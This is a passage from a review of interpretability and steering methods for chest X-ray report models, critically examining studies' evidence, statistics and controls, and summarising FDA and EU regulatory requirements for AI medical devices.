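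The published examples show errors that an average can hide. In one, the radiologist reported free air in the abdomen, pulmonary oedema, atelectasis and small effusions. The original model described large, "unchanged" effusions and "interval progression of pulmonary edema". The steered report mentioned small effusions and a catheter but no oedema, so steering removed a true finding along with the invented comparison. Neither version mentioned the free air, which can be an emergency. The clinical score for this report still rose, from 0.84 to 0.85.

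### Universal boosts and specific suppressors

In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to reduce clinical errors of all kinds in three models that write chest X-ray reports: RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. For each model, they trained SAEs with 32,768 features on 3,000 MIMIC-CXR studies, after removing references to earlier scans.

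To select features, they compared the reports with the most and fewest GREEN errors and kept the 500 or so features per layer whose activation differed most. They then removed each feature in turn while the model rewrote 100 validation reports. Features whose removal reduced errors became "suppressor" candidates (features to suppress), and those whose removal increased errors became "boost" candidates.

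During generation, the method changes the hidden state at four layers. With the study's settings, the change simplifies to

$$h' = h + \alpha\Big(\sum_{j \in \text{boost}} z_j d_j - \sum_{j \in \text{suppress}} z_j d_j\Big)$$

where $z_j$ is a feature's activation and $d_j$ its direction. Unlike a fixed steering vector, the change depends on which features are active at each word. RadVLM worked best with $\alpha$ = 0.2 on 200 validation reports, so the method adds a fifth of each boosted feature's contribution and removes a fifth of each suppressed one's. For the other two models, $\alpha$ was 0.5.

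Scores on the 3,314 MIMIC-CXR test reports, before and after steering, were:

| Model | GREEN | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 27.7 → 28.8 | 18.6 → 21.0 | 47.7 → 50.3 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 28.5 → 31.4 | 16.8 → 19.4 | 53.3 → 52.6 |
| CheXOne | 22.3 → 24.9 | 18.9 → 20.2 | 35.5 → 38.7 |

The researchers also combine four scores into one and report gains of 5.4%, 7.2% and 17.0%. The 17.0% gain looks too high, because applying their formula to CheXOne's separate scores gives a starting value of 26.6, not the reported 25.0, and a gain of about 10%.

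The study presents the method as a way to reduce hallucination, but RadVLM invented more findings after steering:

| Significant errors in RadVLM's reports | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False findings | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
| Missing findings | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 |
| Comparison errors | 265 | 202 | −63 |
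| Total | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 |

False findings rose by 21% and missing findings fell by 8%. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues call this "an error redistribution, not a free lunch". GREEN still went up because recovering a missing finding raises the score more than inventing one lowers it. For example, a report with three matched findings and eight errors scores 3/11, or 0.27. Recovering one missing finding raises the score to 4/11. If the model also invents two findings, the score is 4/13, or 0.31, which is still higher than the original score even though the number of errors has risen from eight to nine.

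The researchers interpret the extra false findings as more complete reporting with some repeated stock phrases. Some may be real findings that the radiologist did not mention, since GREEN counts any finding absent from the reference report as false. But no radiologist checked them, and in one published example the steered model added a deformed vertebra to a report that had scored 1.00.

Results were better on IU-Xray with the same features and strength. Missing findings fell by 850, false findings rose by 223, and total errors fell by 713, but CheXbert F1 dropped from 49.2 to 47.0.

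The rise in false findings on both datasets suggests a problem with how the method selects features to boost. If removing a feature makes a report worse, amplifying it won't necessarily make the report better. In layer 24, false findings increased when any one of 494 of the 500 candidate features was removed, and it's unlikely that nearly all the candidates specifically prevent invented findings. Every test used the same 100 original reports for comparison, so if those happened to contain unusually few false findings, almost any change to the model's internal states would seem to add some.

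"Universal" in the title refers to a comparison between models. For each model, the researchers averaged how much removing its boost features changed the four main error types. These averages had cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.95 between models, while the suppressors' similarities were as low as 0.25. The researchers conclude that models write good reports in similar ways but hallucinate in different ways. For example, some boost features respond to phrases such as "There is no evidence of", while one suppressor responds to a stock list of negatives at the end of a report.

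A high cosine similarity between two models' changes in four error types is weak evidence that the models share a mechanism. Suppose removing one model's boost features adds 0.3 false findings and 0.2 missing findings per report, while removing the other's adds 0.2 false findings and 0.3 missing findings. If both also add 0.02 errors of each of the other two types, the cosine similarity is 0.92, although the two sets of features differ in which error they prevent most. The low similarity for suppressors is more informative and gives developers a good reason to select them separately for each model.

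On the test set, the researchers compare the steered models only with the unsteered ones. They leave comparisons with other methods applied during generation to future work. Steering takes much less compute than reinforcement learning (about 27 GPU-hours against 350), but the researchers don't claim that it can replace fine-tuning.

### Adjusting the output scores instead

A developer can also leave the hidden states alone and change the scores from which the model chooses its next word. Zhang and colleagues do this with a separate image classifier that estimates the probability of 14 findings. The model scores each possible next word twice, once with the ordinary prompt and once with the classifier's findings listed in it. Apart from standard generation settings, the final score is

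$$\text{score} = 0.5\log p + 0.5\log p_{\text{hint}} + 0.5\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

where $p$ and $p_{\text{hint}}$ are the word's probabilities under the two prompts and $s$ is the classifier's probability for the finding. The last term applies only to words that name a finding, and a cap limits its effect. If the classifier gives pneumothorax a probability of 0.9, the term adds 1.1 and triples the word's odds. At 0.1, it cuts them to a third.

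With MAIRA-2 on MIMIC-CXR, this raised RadGraph F1 from 16.2 to 19.0 and CheXbert F1 for five common findings from 16.1 to 27.1. Five general-purpose methods of adjusting generation reached at most 16.4 and 19.2, respectively, but they had no access to the classifier, which had been trained on MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert Plus, the CheXbert score rose only from 13.5 to 14.8.

The classifier gives this approach an advantage over steering, because it might detect a small pneumothorax that MAIRA-2's encoder never represented. But it can also rely on its own shortcuts, such as chest drains, and it can't help with findings outside its 14 labels.

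*I²-Med* (Sajid, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) uses BiomedCLIP to judge how well each candidate word fits the image, then multiplies the word's score by a factor that is always above 1 and grows with the fit. This works when scores are positive, but negative scores reverse the effect. If two words both score −2, a factor of 1.3 for the better-fitting word and 1.1 for the other gives −2.6 and −2.2, so the method favours the word that fits less well. Adding a bonus to the score, as Zhang and colleagues do, avoids this.

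Sajid and colleagues tested their method on multiple-choice questions, not reports. Its accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 69.1% for a model with the same limit on reasoning length. They claim the method reduces hallucination but don't count hallucinations, so the experiment provides little evidence about invented findings.

Neither method identifies why the model makes the error. This doesn't matter if the only aim is a better report, and Zhang and colleagues achieved larger gains on their main benchmark than steering clearly produced in either steering study. An internal explanation would be worth the extra work if developers could use it to predict which errors an intervention would remove. The SAE study labelled features by error type for this purpose, but boosting features that seemed to prevent false findings did not prevent them.

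*LEAD* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier for each disease and feeds its internal features into every layer of the language model, with learned gates that control how much each word receives. It also fine-tunes the model, so any improvement can't be credited to the change in hidden states alone.

### Who counted omissions, and who asked radiologists?

| Study | Omissions | Evaluation by radiologists |
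|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Not counted separately | Left to future work |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Counted automatically with GREEN | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not counted separately | None in the main results |
| Sajid and colleagues | No reports tested | None |

Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used F1 scores, which account for omitted findings as well as false ones. But F1 can rise even when one of these errors becomes more common. Zhang and colleagues describe one stage of their method as reducing omissions and the other as reducing false findings. Removing either stage lowered the CheXbert scores, but those scores don't show which kind of error increased.

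Human review is feasible for current models. For *RadRef* (2026), two radiologists who didn't know the automatic metrics' scores marked false findings and omissions in 100 reports by MAIRA-2 and LLaVA-Rad, and in the original radiologists' reports on the same X-rays. Their agreement on omissions was modest (tau-b 0.386), so a steering study would need several readers and clear rules for what counts as an omission, especially to confirm a change as small as the 8% fall in RadVLM's missing findings.

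## How should a mechanistic study of a medical model be judged?

Suppose a team reports that one attention head makes a model miss pneumothoraces and that removing it restores detection. The head may be responsible, but the same result could come from mislabelled films, the model relying on chest drains, a lucky choice among a thousand heads, or a general shift towards answering "Yes". Each test below helps to exclude one of these other explanations. Their order matters because later tests can't make up for earlier failures. For example, if the labels are wrong, even a well-controlled intervention won't explain why the model misses pneumothoraces.

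### Are the labels right, and what else differs between the films?

Random label errors make a probe look worse than it is. Suppose a probe detects 80% of real pneumothoraces and gives false alarms on 20% of normal films. If a fifth of the films labelled positive show no pneumothorax, the probe will seem to detect only 68% (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%). Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can make a probe look better than it is. For example, if films are still labelled positive after a drain has removed the air, a probe that detects the drain will seem to detect pneumothorax.

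Labels from language models need checking too. For PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan used GPT-5-mini to check whether each rewording kept the meaning of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed with it on 42 of 500 pairs (8.4%), while MedGemma 4B changed its answer on only 6.7% of the revised MIMIC-CXR rewordings. Label errors could therefore explain a good part of the apparent inconsistency, though GPT-5-mini may have already rejected some of the disputed pairs. Both models could also make the same mistake, such as accepting a wrong synonym. Clinicians could estimate the error rate by reviewing a few hundred pairs, including many where the answer changed.

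Even with correct labels, films with and without a disease may differ in other ways, such as the scanner, the view or the presence of a drain. Researchers can leave out the affected films, match the two groups, or edit the films so that only the disease differs. Kale and Bajwa matched their swapped films by view, so a change of view can't explain a changed answer. Their information about drains is weaker. MedGemma and Qwen2.5-VL flagged drains on 54.0% and 52.7% of 150 positive films, but the two models may have flagged different films.

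### Choosing a component and testing it on other patients

A search through many components will almost always find one that seems to matter. Suppose none of the 1,152 heads in Hulu-Med 4B had any effect, and each head's estimated effect had a standard error of one percentage point. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the largest estimate would be about 3.3 points. On new patients, that head's estimated effect would average zero. Researchers should therefore choose components on one group of patients, tune the intervention on a second, and report results on a third.

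In CRAFT, Zhu and colleagues chose heads on one set of questions and tested them on another, but they partly used test results to decide how strongly to weaken each layer while searching for the heads that discourage abstention. The setting they chose raised abstention by 9.7 points, compared with about 3.2 for most of the alternatives. These figures match InternVL3.5's results on SLAKE, where the test set had 31 images, so the increases amount to three images and one image. They also say they split the data by example, but not whether they kept questions about the same image together.

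Sadanandan and Behzadan used the same 158 cases to find Feature 3818 and to patch it. The cases came from the MIMIC-CXR results, so many of them were probably also in the later test that suppressed the feature on MIMIC-CXR questions. The PadChest results are a cleaner test because none of the 158 cases came from that dataset.

### Why intervene, and how can an intervention mislead?

A feature can predict an error without contributing to it. Sadanandan and Behzadan found five other features that predicted flips, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.68. Suppressing all five together lowered the flip rate only from 15.6% to 14.1%, while suppressing Feature 3818 alone lowered it to 10.8%. Probing without intervention couldn't have revealed this difference.

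An intervention can create an effect that doesn't occur in ordinary use. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 2 on films with a pneumothorax and 0 on all others, but later layers ignore it, so it has no effect on the answer. The second would affect the answer if it changed, but it is 0 on every film. If a researcher copies only the part of the state along the direction (1, 1) from a positive film into a negative one, the state changes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the answer may change because the second number has risen. Copying the whole state would give (2, 0) and leave the answer the same, which would show that the model doesn't use the first number. Interventions on SAE features can have the same problem because each feature is also a single direction.

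The usual summary, the percentage of the margin recovered, can also mislead. Suppose one rewording lowers the margin by 10 and the patch restores 2, while another lowers it by 0.5 and the patch restores 0.45. The recoveries are 20% and 90%, which average 55%, but the patch restored only 23% of the total loss. Sadanandan and Behzadan's figure of 44.8% is such an average, but they also report the average change in the margin, 1.31, which doesn't have this problem.

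Zhu and colleagues argue mathematically that CRAFT's interventions remove confounding. Setting a head's output directly shows what that output does in the runs they tested, but not what it represents or whether the two prompts differ in anything besides the conflict with the image. They also say that the remaining heads don't compensate when one is removed. This is true within a layer, where the heads' outputs are added together, but heads in later layers receive a changed hidden state and may partly compensate.

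### Which controls does an intervention need?

| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Self-patch | Copies a saved value back into the same run | There is an error in the code |
| Random donor | Copies in a value from an unrelated example | Any similar disturbance changes the answer |
| Same-answer donor | Copies in a value from a different question that also gets "Yes" | The value carries "Yes" rather than the finding |
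| Matched component | Changes another head in the same layer, or a random direction of the same length | The choice of head or direction doesn't matter |

*Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Thube, 2025) used self-patches and random donors with general-purpose models. LLaVA-1.5 agreed with 78% of the visibly false statements tested, such as one that placed a couch above a teddy bear. Thube copied internal values from runs where the model had correctly rejected a false statement into runs where it had not. This corrected the answer in 23% of cases.

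A same-answer donor is especially important in an experiment like this. If values from any run that ended in "FALSE" also produced "FALSE", the patch would be transferring an answer rather than information about the image. Controls can't correct a wrong description of the model, however. Thube locates the largest effects in "mid-to-late cross-attention layers", but LLaVA-1.5 has no cross-attention layers. The largest effects in Thube's plot are at layers 7 and 8, which would be early in a 32-layer model.

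### How do probes and concept labels mislead?

A probe can learn an association that the model itself doesn't represent. Researchers can measure this with a control task, such as assigning a random label to each finding named in a question (1 for pneumothorax and effusion, 0 for nodule and mass) and training a probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a successful probe must have learned for itself which label goes with which name. If the probe reaches 95% accuracy on the control task, a similar score on a real property of the question is weak evidence that the model represents that property.

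Probing for another finding also gives a useful comparison. In Kale and Bajwa's audit, Qwen2.5-VL's last-layer probe scored 0.549 for nodules and 0.545 for pneumothorax, so pneumothorax was not unusually hard to read from that layer.

SAE labels can score well even when they are much too broad. Suppose a feature is active only on effusions after surgery, but its label is "pleural effusion". All 100 texts that activate it mention an effusion, and so do ten of 100 random texts that don't activate it. A language model that uses the label to predict which texts activate the feature has a recall of 1 and a precision of 100/110, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.95. If the inactive texts all described effusions without surgery, precision would drop to 0.5 and $F_1$ to 0.67. Bouzid and colleagues suggest using such "hard" negatives in future work on MAIRA-2. They found that recall was consistently higher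 than precision, a sign that the labels tended to be too broad.

Clinicians should check labels against X-rays as well as report text, without knowing which films activated the feature. They should include films that a nearby concept would explain, such as a drain without a pneumothorax. Raw agreement between reviewers can be misleading for rare concepts. If two radiologists each mark a concept on 10% of films, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Actual agreement of 90% then gives a Cohen's kappa of only 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

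$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

### What does the repair cost, and would something simpler work?

An intervention can reduce one kind of error by making the model worse in other ways. Researchers should therefore count the correct answers lost and compare the result with those of simpler remedies. CRAFT includes such a comparison for Hulu-Med 4B on SLAKE. The last column shows the rise in abstention divided by the loss of correct answers.

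| Method | Abstains on masked images (%) | Correct answers lost on intact images (%) | Points gained per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.9 | 0 | – |
| Fine-tuning on conflict examples | 54.6 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Preference tuning | 57.6 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Selected heads removed | 65.2 | 9.3 | 2.9 |

Zhu and colleagues emphasise that, among the methods that need no training, removing heads raises abstention the most. But both kinds of training lose far fewer correct answers for each additional abstention, so they are probably better for a hospital where most images are usable.

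The case for removing heads is stronger when the problem is misleading text. With the heads removed, Hulu-Med 4B followed the misleading text on 14.4% of VQA-RAD questions, compared with 19.5% after preference tuning and 28.5–34.1% with three existing methods that change the output scores or hidden states. Removing the heads lost 3.6% of correct answers, slightly more than preference tuning (2.6%) but less than half as many as any of the three existing methods. Zhu and colleagues don't report the simplest alternative, a prompt that tells the model to trust the image over the text.

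### How much can the numbers support?

Zero detections don't prove that a model can never detect a disease. If its true detection rate is $p$ and the films are independent, the chance of missing all 432 is $(1-p)^{432}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{432} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/432} \approx 0.0069$$

A model that detects 0.7% of pneumothoraces could still miss all 432. (A two-sided 95% interval extends to 0.85%.) The upper bound on the detection rate is higher for smaller samples, at 2.1% for the 144 largest lesions in SIIM-ACR and 3.0% for the 100 films tested at full resolution. The failures are serious even at these upper bounds.

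Repeated questions about the same film add much less information than new films. Kale and Bajwa describe Qwen2.5-VL's failures as covering "1,728 positive images", but these were 432 images, each shown with four prompts. The 1,728 results are not independent, so they don't justify lowering the bound to 0.17%.

Several films from one patient cause the same problem. Suppose the 432 films came from 144 patients with three films each, and a model always gave the same answer for all of a patient's films. The study would then have only 144 independent observations, and the upper bound would be 2.1%. In less extreme cases, a common approximation for the effective sample size is

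$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $m$ is the number per patient, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same patient. The audit's 6,048 questions came from 4,054 patients, or about 1.5 each. If $\rho$ were 0.5, they would be worth about 4,850 independent questions.

Kale and Bajwa computed their probe intervals by resampling whole patients, which allows for correlation between data from the same patient. The revised PSF-Med has 3,266 MIMIC-CXR questions about only 999 images. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe resampling the test set but don't mention patients or images. If they resampled individual questions, their intervals are probably too narrow, because questions about the same image aren't independent.

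Small samples can also make an intervention look more effective than it is. In Zhu and colleagues' test of InternVL3.5 on 31 masked images, three answers changed to "unknown" and none changed back. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³), so chance could easily explain this result.

How much a finding of no difference shows also depends on how small a gap the study could detect. The audit's comparisons by sex and age had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 5 percentage points, so they could easily have missed smaller gaps.

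### What counts as a replication?

Repeating an experiment on new films from the same hospital tests whether the first result was due to chance, but not whether it depends on that hospital's scanners or patients. SIIM-ACR's organisers added better labels to films from the same National Institutes of Health collection that supplied ChestX-ray14, so the dataset doesn't provide data from a second hospital, although Kale and Bajwa call it independent.

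A feature that contributes to flips in MedGemma may do little to explain flips in other models, which may fail for different reasons. In PSF-Med, whether one model flipped on a question was only weakly correlated with whether another model did (0.07 on average).

CRAFT directly tests transfer between models. Removing the heads selected for abstention in one model had almost no effect in the other or made it abstain less, with changes between −3.0 and +0.4 points. Head positions don't normally correspond between models, so this doesn't refute the original result. A better replication would repeat the whole search in the second model and check whether removing the heads found there has the same effect.

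Results should also hold for other types of image. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated their method on multi-slice CT and MRI inputs, which could involve different patterns of image tokens.

### Can the method find a cause that researchers already know?

The tests so far look for errors in a particular study. Researchers can also test the method itself by building a model with a known fault. For a pneumothorax model, they could do this in four steps:

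1. Add a small white triangle to 90% of the training films with a pneumothorax and 10% of those without, and fine-tune the model on them.
2. Fine-tune a second copy on films where the triangle appears equally often in both groups.
3. Confirm from the outputs that adding a triangle changes the first model's answers but not the second's.
4. Ask a team that doesn't know which model is which to look for the shortcut.

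Suppose adding the triangle to normal films changes 60% of the first model's answers and 2% of the second's. If removing the heads the team identifies lowers the 60% to 10%, and the model still detects pneumothoraces on unmarked films, the method has found the shortcut. If the team also reports a triangle shortcut in the second model, the method produces false positives.

Boland and colleagues planted shortcuts of this kind, using noise and red squares. Pedersen and colleagues' results on real drains and scanners were much harder to interpret. Passing a test with a planted triangle is therefore only a minimum requirement, because a real shortcut may be weaker, more widely distributed in the model, and closely tied to the disease.

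CRAFT shows that the inserted sentence changed the model's answer, but it has no independent record of which heads were responsible, so it can't calculate how many of the right heads its search found.

General benchmarks address this problem in text models. Tracr, a 2023 tool from DeepMind, converts a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know in advance what each component does. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) compares methods for locating the components and variables behind a model's answers. On its test of locating variables, SAE features did no better than the model's ordinary neurons. AxBench, the steering benchmark, measures how well a method controls the output, not whether it has found a cause. Good results on any of these benchmarks don't ensure that a method works on a model with billions of parameters and hundreds of image tokens.

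### How do four medical studies compare?

In the table, "not reported" means that the main text of the paper gives no result.

| Test | Kale and Bajwa, pneumothorax audit | Zhu and colleagues, CRAFT | Sadanandan and Behzadan, PSF-Med | Bouzid and colleagues, MAIRA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy labels | Met: radiologists' outlines in SIIM-ACR | Met: mostly clinicians' annotations | Partly met: language models judged the rewordings | Not reported: accuracy of GPT-4o's scores |
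| Confounders removed | Partly met: no drain-free test on SIIM-ACR | Partly met: same image, but no control rectangle | Partly met: some rewordings may change the meaning | Not met: image and report text not separated |
| Selection on separate data | Met | Partly met: one setting chosen on test data | Partly met: PadChest only | Partly met: separate examples for scoring labels |
| Intervention | Not met | Met | Met | Met |
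| Random and matched controls | Partly met: a second finding for the probe | Partly met: random heads, but not from the same layers | Partly met: good for suppression, weak for patching | Not reported |
| Collateral damage measured | Does not apply | Partly met: needless abstention not counted | Partly met: overall accuracy only | Met: off-target changes in 7,906 studies |
| Simple baseline | Partly met: answer margin on one dataset | Partly met: fine-tuning, but no prompt | Met: fixed question template | Not reported |
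| Replication | Partly met: several models, one type of image | Partly met: several models and datasets | Partly met: second hospital, one model | Not met |
| Clinical review of concept labels | Does not apply | Does not apply | Not met | Not reported |

Adding up the marks would be misleading because the studies make different claims. The audit's lack of an intervention doesn't affect its main result, that two models detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces, but it leaves much weaker support for the explanation that the models represent the finding internally and suppress it at the output.

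CRAFT has the best evidence that particular components contribute to an error, because its heads also work on separate questions and the search gives similar results in several models. PSF-Med has a better simple baseline, but its evidence for one feature comes from a single model and partly from the cases used to find that feature. Its narrower claim, that changing the feature can change MedGemma's answers, is well supported.

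The MAIRA-2 study meets the fewest tests, but its main conclusion is only that steering with labelled features often changes the wrong parts of a report. These changes would be a problem whatever their cause. The main uncertainty is whether GPT-4o classified them correctly, which radiologists could check on a sample of the reports.

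## What could internal evidence add to clinical approval and monitoring?

To sell X-ray software to hospitals in the United States or the European Union, a company has to convince regulators that the software is safe and works. Most of the evidence regulators ask for is about how the software performs, not about the attention heads or features behind its answers. Internal evidence would be worth adding if it revealed failures that performance tests miss or helped explain a failure that had harmed a patient.

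### What the FDA asks for

The most relevant US document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), in which the Food and Drug Administration recommends what manufacturers should submit. The FDA's website still listed it as a draft in July 2026, and even a final version would contain recommendations rather than binding rules. A company that followed it for a pneumothorax detector would:

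- test the product on patients from hospitals that did not supply the training data, perhaps from at least three US sites in different regions;
- report the results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital and equipment;
- compare how well radiologists read films with and without the product (a reader study), if it is meant to assist them;
- explain any difference between the version it tested and the version it sells;
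- plan how to detect a fall in performance after the product goes on sale.

The FDA also asks for a description of the model that would let a competent AI practitioner build an equivalent one. The description should cover the architecture, parameters, training settings and the data used for any pre-trained model, which may be hard to provide if another developer trained it. This shows how the company built the model, but not what the hidden states represent or which of them affect the answer. The FDA doesn't mention probes, activation patching or SAEs in its recommendations on model description and validation.

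For transparency, the FDA wants the labelling to state the product's known limitations and explain any visualisation that accompanies its output. Explaining a heatmap, however, wouldn't by itself establish that it marks the evidence the model used.

### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evaluation before sale and surveillance afterwards. The EU's AI Act also sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess.

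Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, explain that the AI Act requires that users get enough information to interpret a high-risk system's outputs, understand its limitations and oversee it. The Act doesn't prescribe heatmaps or any other explanation method. A company could use internal evidence to help meet these duties, but could also meet them in other ways.

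These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by a year, to August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines due on combining the AI Act with product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission due to specify which AI Act duties it will limit where product law gives equivalent protection |
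| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance due on monitoring plans for products already on sale |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other products already on the market before August 2028 have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that date. If retraining a model counts as a significant design change, an older product whose model is retrained after that date could have to meet the new duties.

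The duties for medical devices may also shrink. The European Commission (2025) has proposed changes to both laws. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), the changes would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to Section B products, so requirements for AI would have to come through medical device law instead. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

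### Which products are in use or on the way?

In September 2026, the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which detects and marks suspected abnormalities. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that DeepHealth built the product on a foundation model, a large model trained for general use. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes the product as reportedly one of the first chest X-ray products built on a foundation model to receive clearance, and lists pneumothorax among its findings. The clearance was a 510(k), which means the FDA found the product substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Both articles describe software that detects findings rather than writing reports.

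Two products that draft reports are at an earlier stage. Aidoc (2026) announced that the FDA had given its chest X-ray product, First Read, a Breakthrough Device Designation, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces the same for another company's software. The designation is meant to speed up development and review but doesn't authorise a company to sell the product. HOPPR (2026) offers a vision-language model that describes chest X-rays, for other developers to adapt and build into their own software.

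The pneumothorax audit, CRAFT, PSF-Med and the MAIRA-2 study examined research models rather than these commercial products. Their results may not apply to the products, because a product may use a different encoder, a higher resolution or extra software that checks the model's output.

### Should clinical validation carry the weight?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, recommend thorough validation, including on data from other hospitals, and advise against requiring explanations for clinical use. A heatmap can show where a model found evidence but not what it found there, so a clinician may read a sensible reason into a bad decision.

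Barbosa and colleagues call explainability "a required complement" that doesn't replace existing legal procedures. They argue that explanation methods can help detect bias and spurious correlations, but acknowledge that explanations can be inaccurate or misleading.

The case for internal evidence is easiest to defend where a test set contains the same shortcut as the training data. Suppose a company tests a pneumothorax detector on 400 positive films, of which 360 show a chest drain. The model detects 95% of the films with a drain and 45% of those without, so it finds 342 + 18 = 360 of the 400, or 90%. Adding more hospitals won't reveal the problem if they also tend to take films after inserting the drain. Results broken down by age, sex and scanner might look fine too.

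The FDA warns that spurious correlations are particularly hard to identify when the development and validation data share a confounder. Its main remedy is more representative data and more subgroup analysis, which would work here if someone thought to separate the films with a drain from those without. Internal evidence could suggest that subgroup, but measuring the 45% detection rate would still require an ordinary performance test.

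The two positions are compatible if developers use internal evidence to decide what to test and regulators judge the product by the test results. They conflict mainly over whether to show explanations to clinicians, a question experiments can address.

### How do explanations affect clinicians' decisions?

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians to judge from written cases, which included chest X-rays, whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The AI predictions they saw came from either a standard model or one deliberately biased, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see the predictions with or without heatmaps.

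Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps for the biased model marked irrelevant features, such as bone, which gave clinicians a reason to distrust it. But the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may not have helped at all, and the clinicians still did much worse than they had without AI. Even a heatmap that correctly reveals a shortcut may not protect patients if the clinician doesn't recognise what it means.

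In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians eight chest X-ray cases with advice from a simulated AI assistant. The assistant explained its advice either by marking the relevant part of the X-ray or by comparing the X-ray with examples from earlier cases. When the advice was correct, physicians were right more often with the marked region (92.8%) than with the comparison (85.3%). When the advice was wrong, neither type of explanation prevented most errors, and physicians were right only 23.6% of the time with the marked region and 26.1% with the comparison.

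Both experiments used prepared cases rather than hospital patients, and both tested explanations shown to clinicians. They don't reveal whether using a probe or an SAE would help a developer find more faults.

### Choosing which cases to test

Suppose an SAE feature that seems to represent chest tubes is active on most of a model's false pneumothorax reports. The developer could add films to the test set that show a tube but no pneumothorax, and others that show a pneumothorax but no tube. If the tubes turn out not to cause the errors, the developer has wasted some films and a radiologist's time, but the mistake hasn't led to the approval of a bad model. Imperfect internal evidence is therefore more acceptable for choosing test cases than for making a decision about one patient.

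There is little evidence that such leads find new failures. In the pneumothorax audit, in CRAFT and in PSF-Med, researchers first saw or provoked the failure in the outputs and then looked for a cause inside the model. Oakden-Rayner found the problem with drains by inspecting images and labels, without using hidden states.

Searching for leads requires access to hidden states, which the manufacturer has. A hospital or regulator can run the resulting tests without that access, so the manufacturer could share a list of risky cases even if it kept the model closed.

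### Investigating an incident

Suppose a model answers "No" for a film with a pneumothorax, the radiologist accepts the answer, and the lung collapses further. An investigator first has to reproduce the answer, which requires the original film, the exact prompt, the generation settings and the same version of the model. With these, the investigator can also recompute the hidden states, which spares the hospital the high expense of storing them. At two bytes per number, the hidden states of MedGemma 4B's image tokens alone would take about 45 megabytes per film, or 4.5 terabytes for 100,000 films.

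The investigator should then change the inputs. If the referral wrongly said "no pneumothorax" and deleting that sentence changes the answer to "Yes", the investigator has found a cause without looking inside the model. If no such change corrects the answer, a probe might help show whether the finding reached the language model.

A probe that works on average may be almost useless for a single film, however. Suppose its scores for positive and negative films follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

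$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A film with the average score for positive films is then $e^{d^2/2}$ times as likely to come from the positive group as from the negative one, before taking into account how common the disease is. For the AUC of 0.716 that Qwen2.5-VL's probe reached on SIIM-ACR, this ratio is only 1.4. With an AUC of 0.95, it would be about 15. An investigator with the weaker probe could not say with any confidence whether the model had represented this patient's pneumothorax.

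Metzger and colleagues describe a hypothetical incident in which a language model recommends an unsafe drug. They suggest that internal analysis might show whether the model failed to use an allergy mentioned in the prompt or had learned a spurious association. This use is reasonable, but they did not test it. CRAFT and PSF-Med provide better evidence that patching and ablation can identify what contributes to an error, though mostly across many cases rather than in a single incident.

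### Checking a model after an update

A model's errors can change greatly between versions even when its average accuracy does not. If the old and new versions are each right on 900 of 1,000 films, they may fail on the same 100 films or on two entirely different sets of 100. In the second case, the update has fixed 100 errors and introduced 100 others. A company can find this out by comparing the two versions' answers film by film, without any internal analysis.

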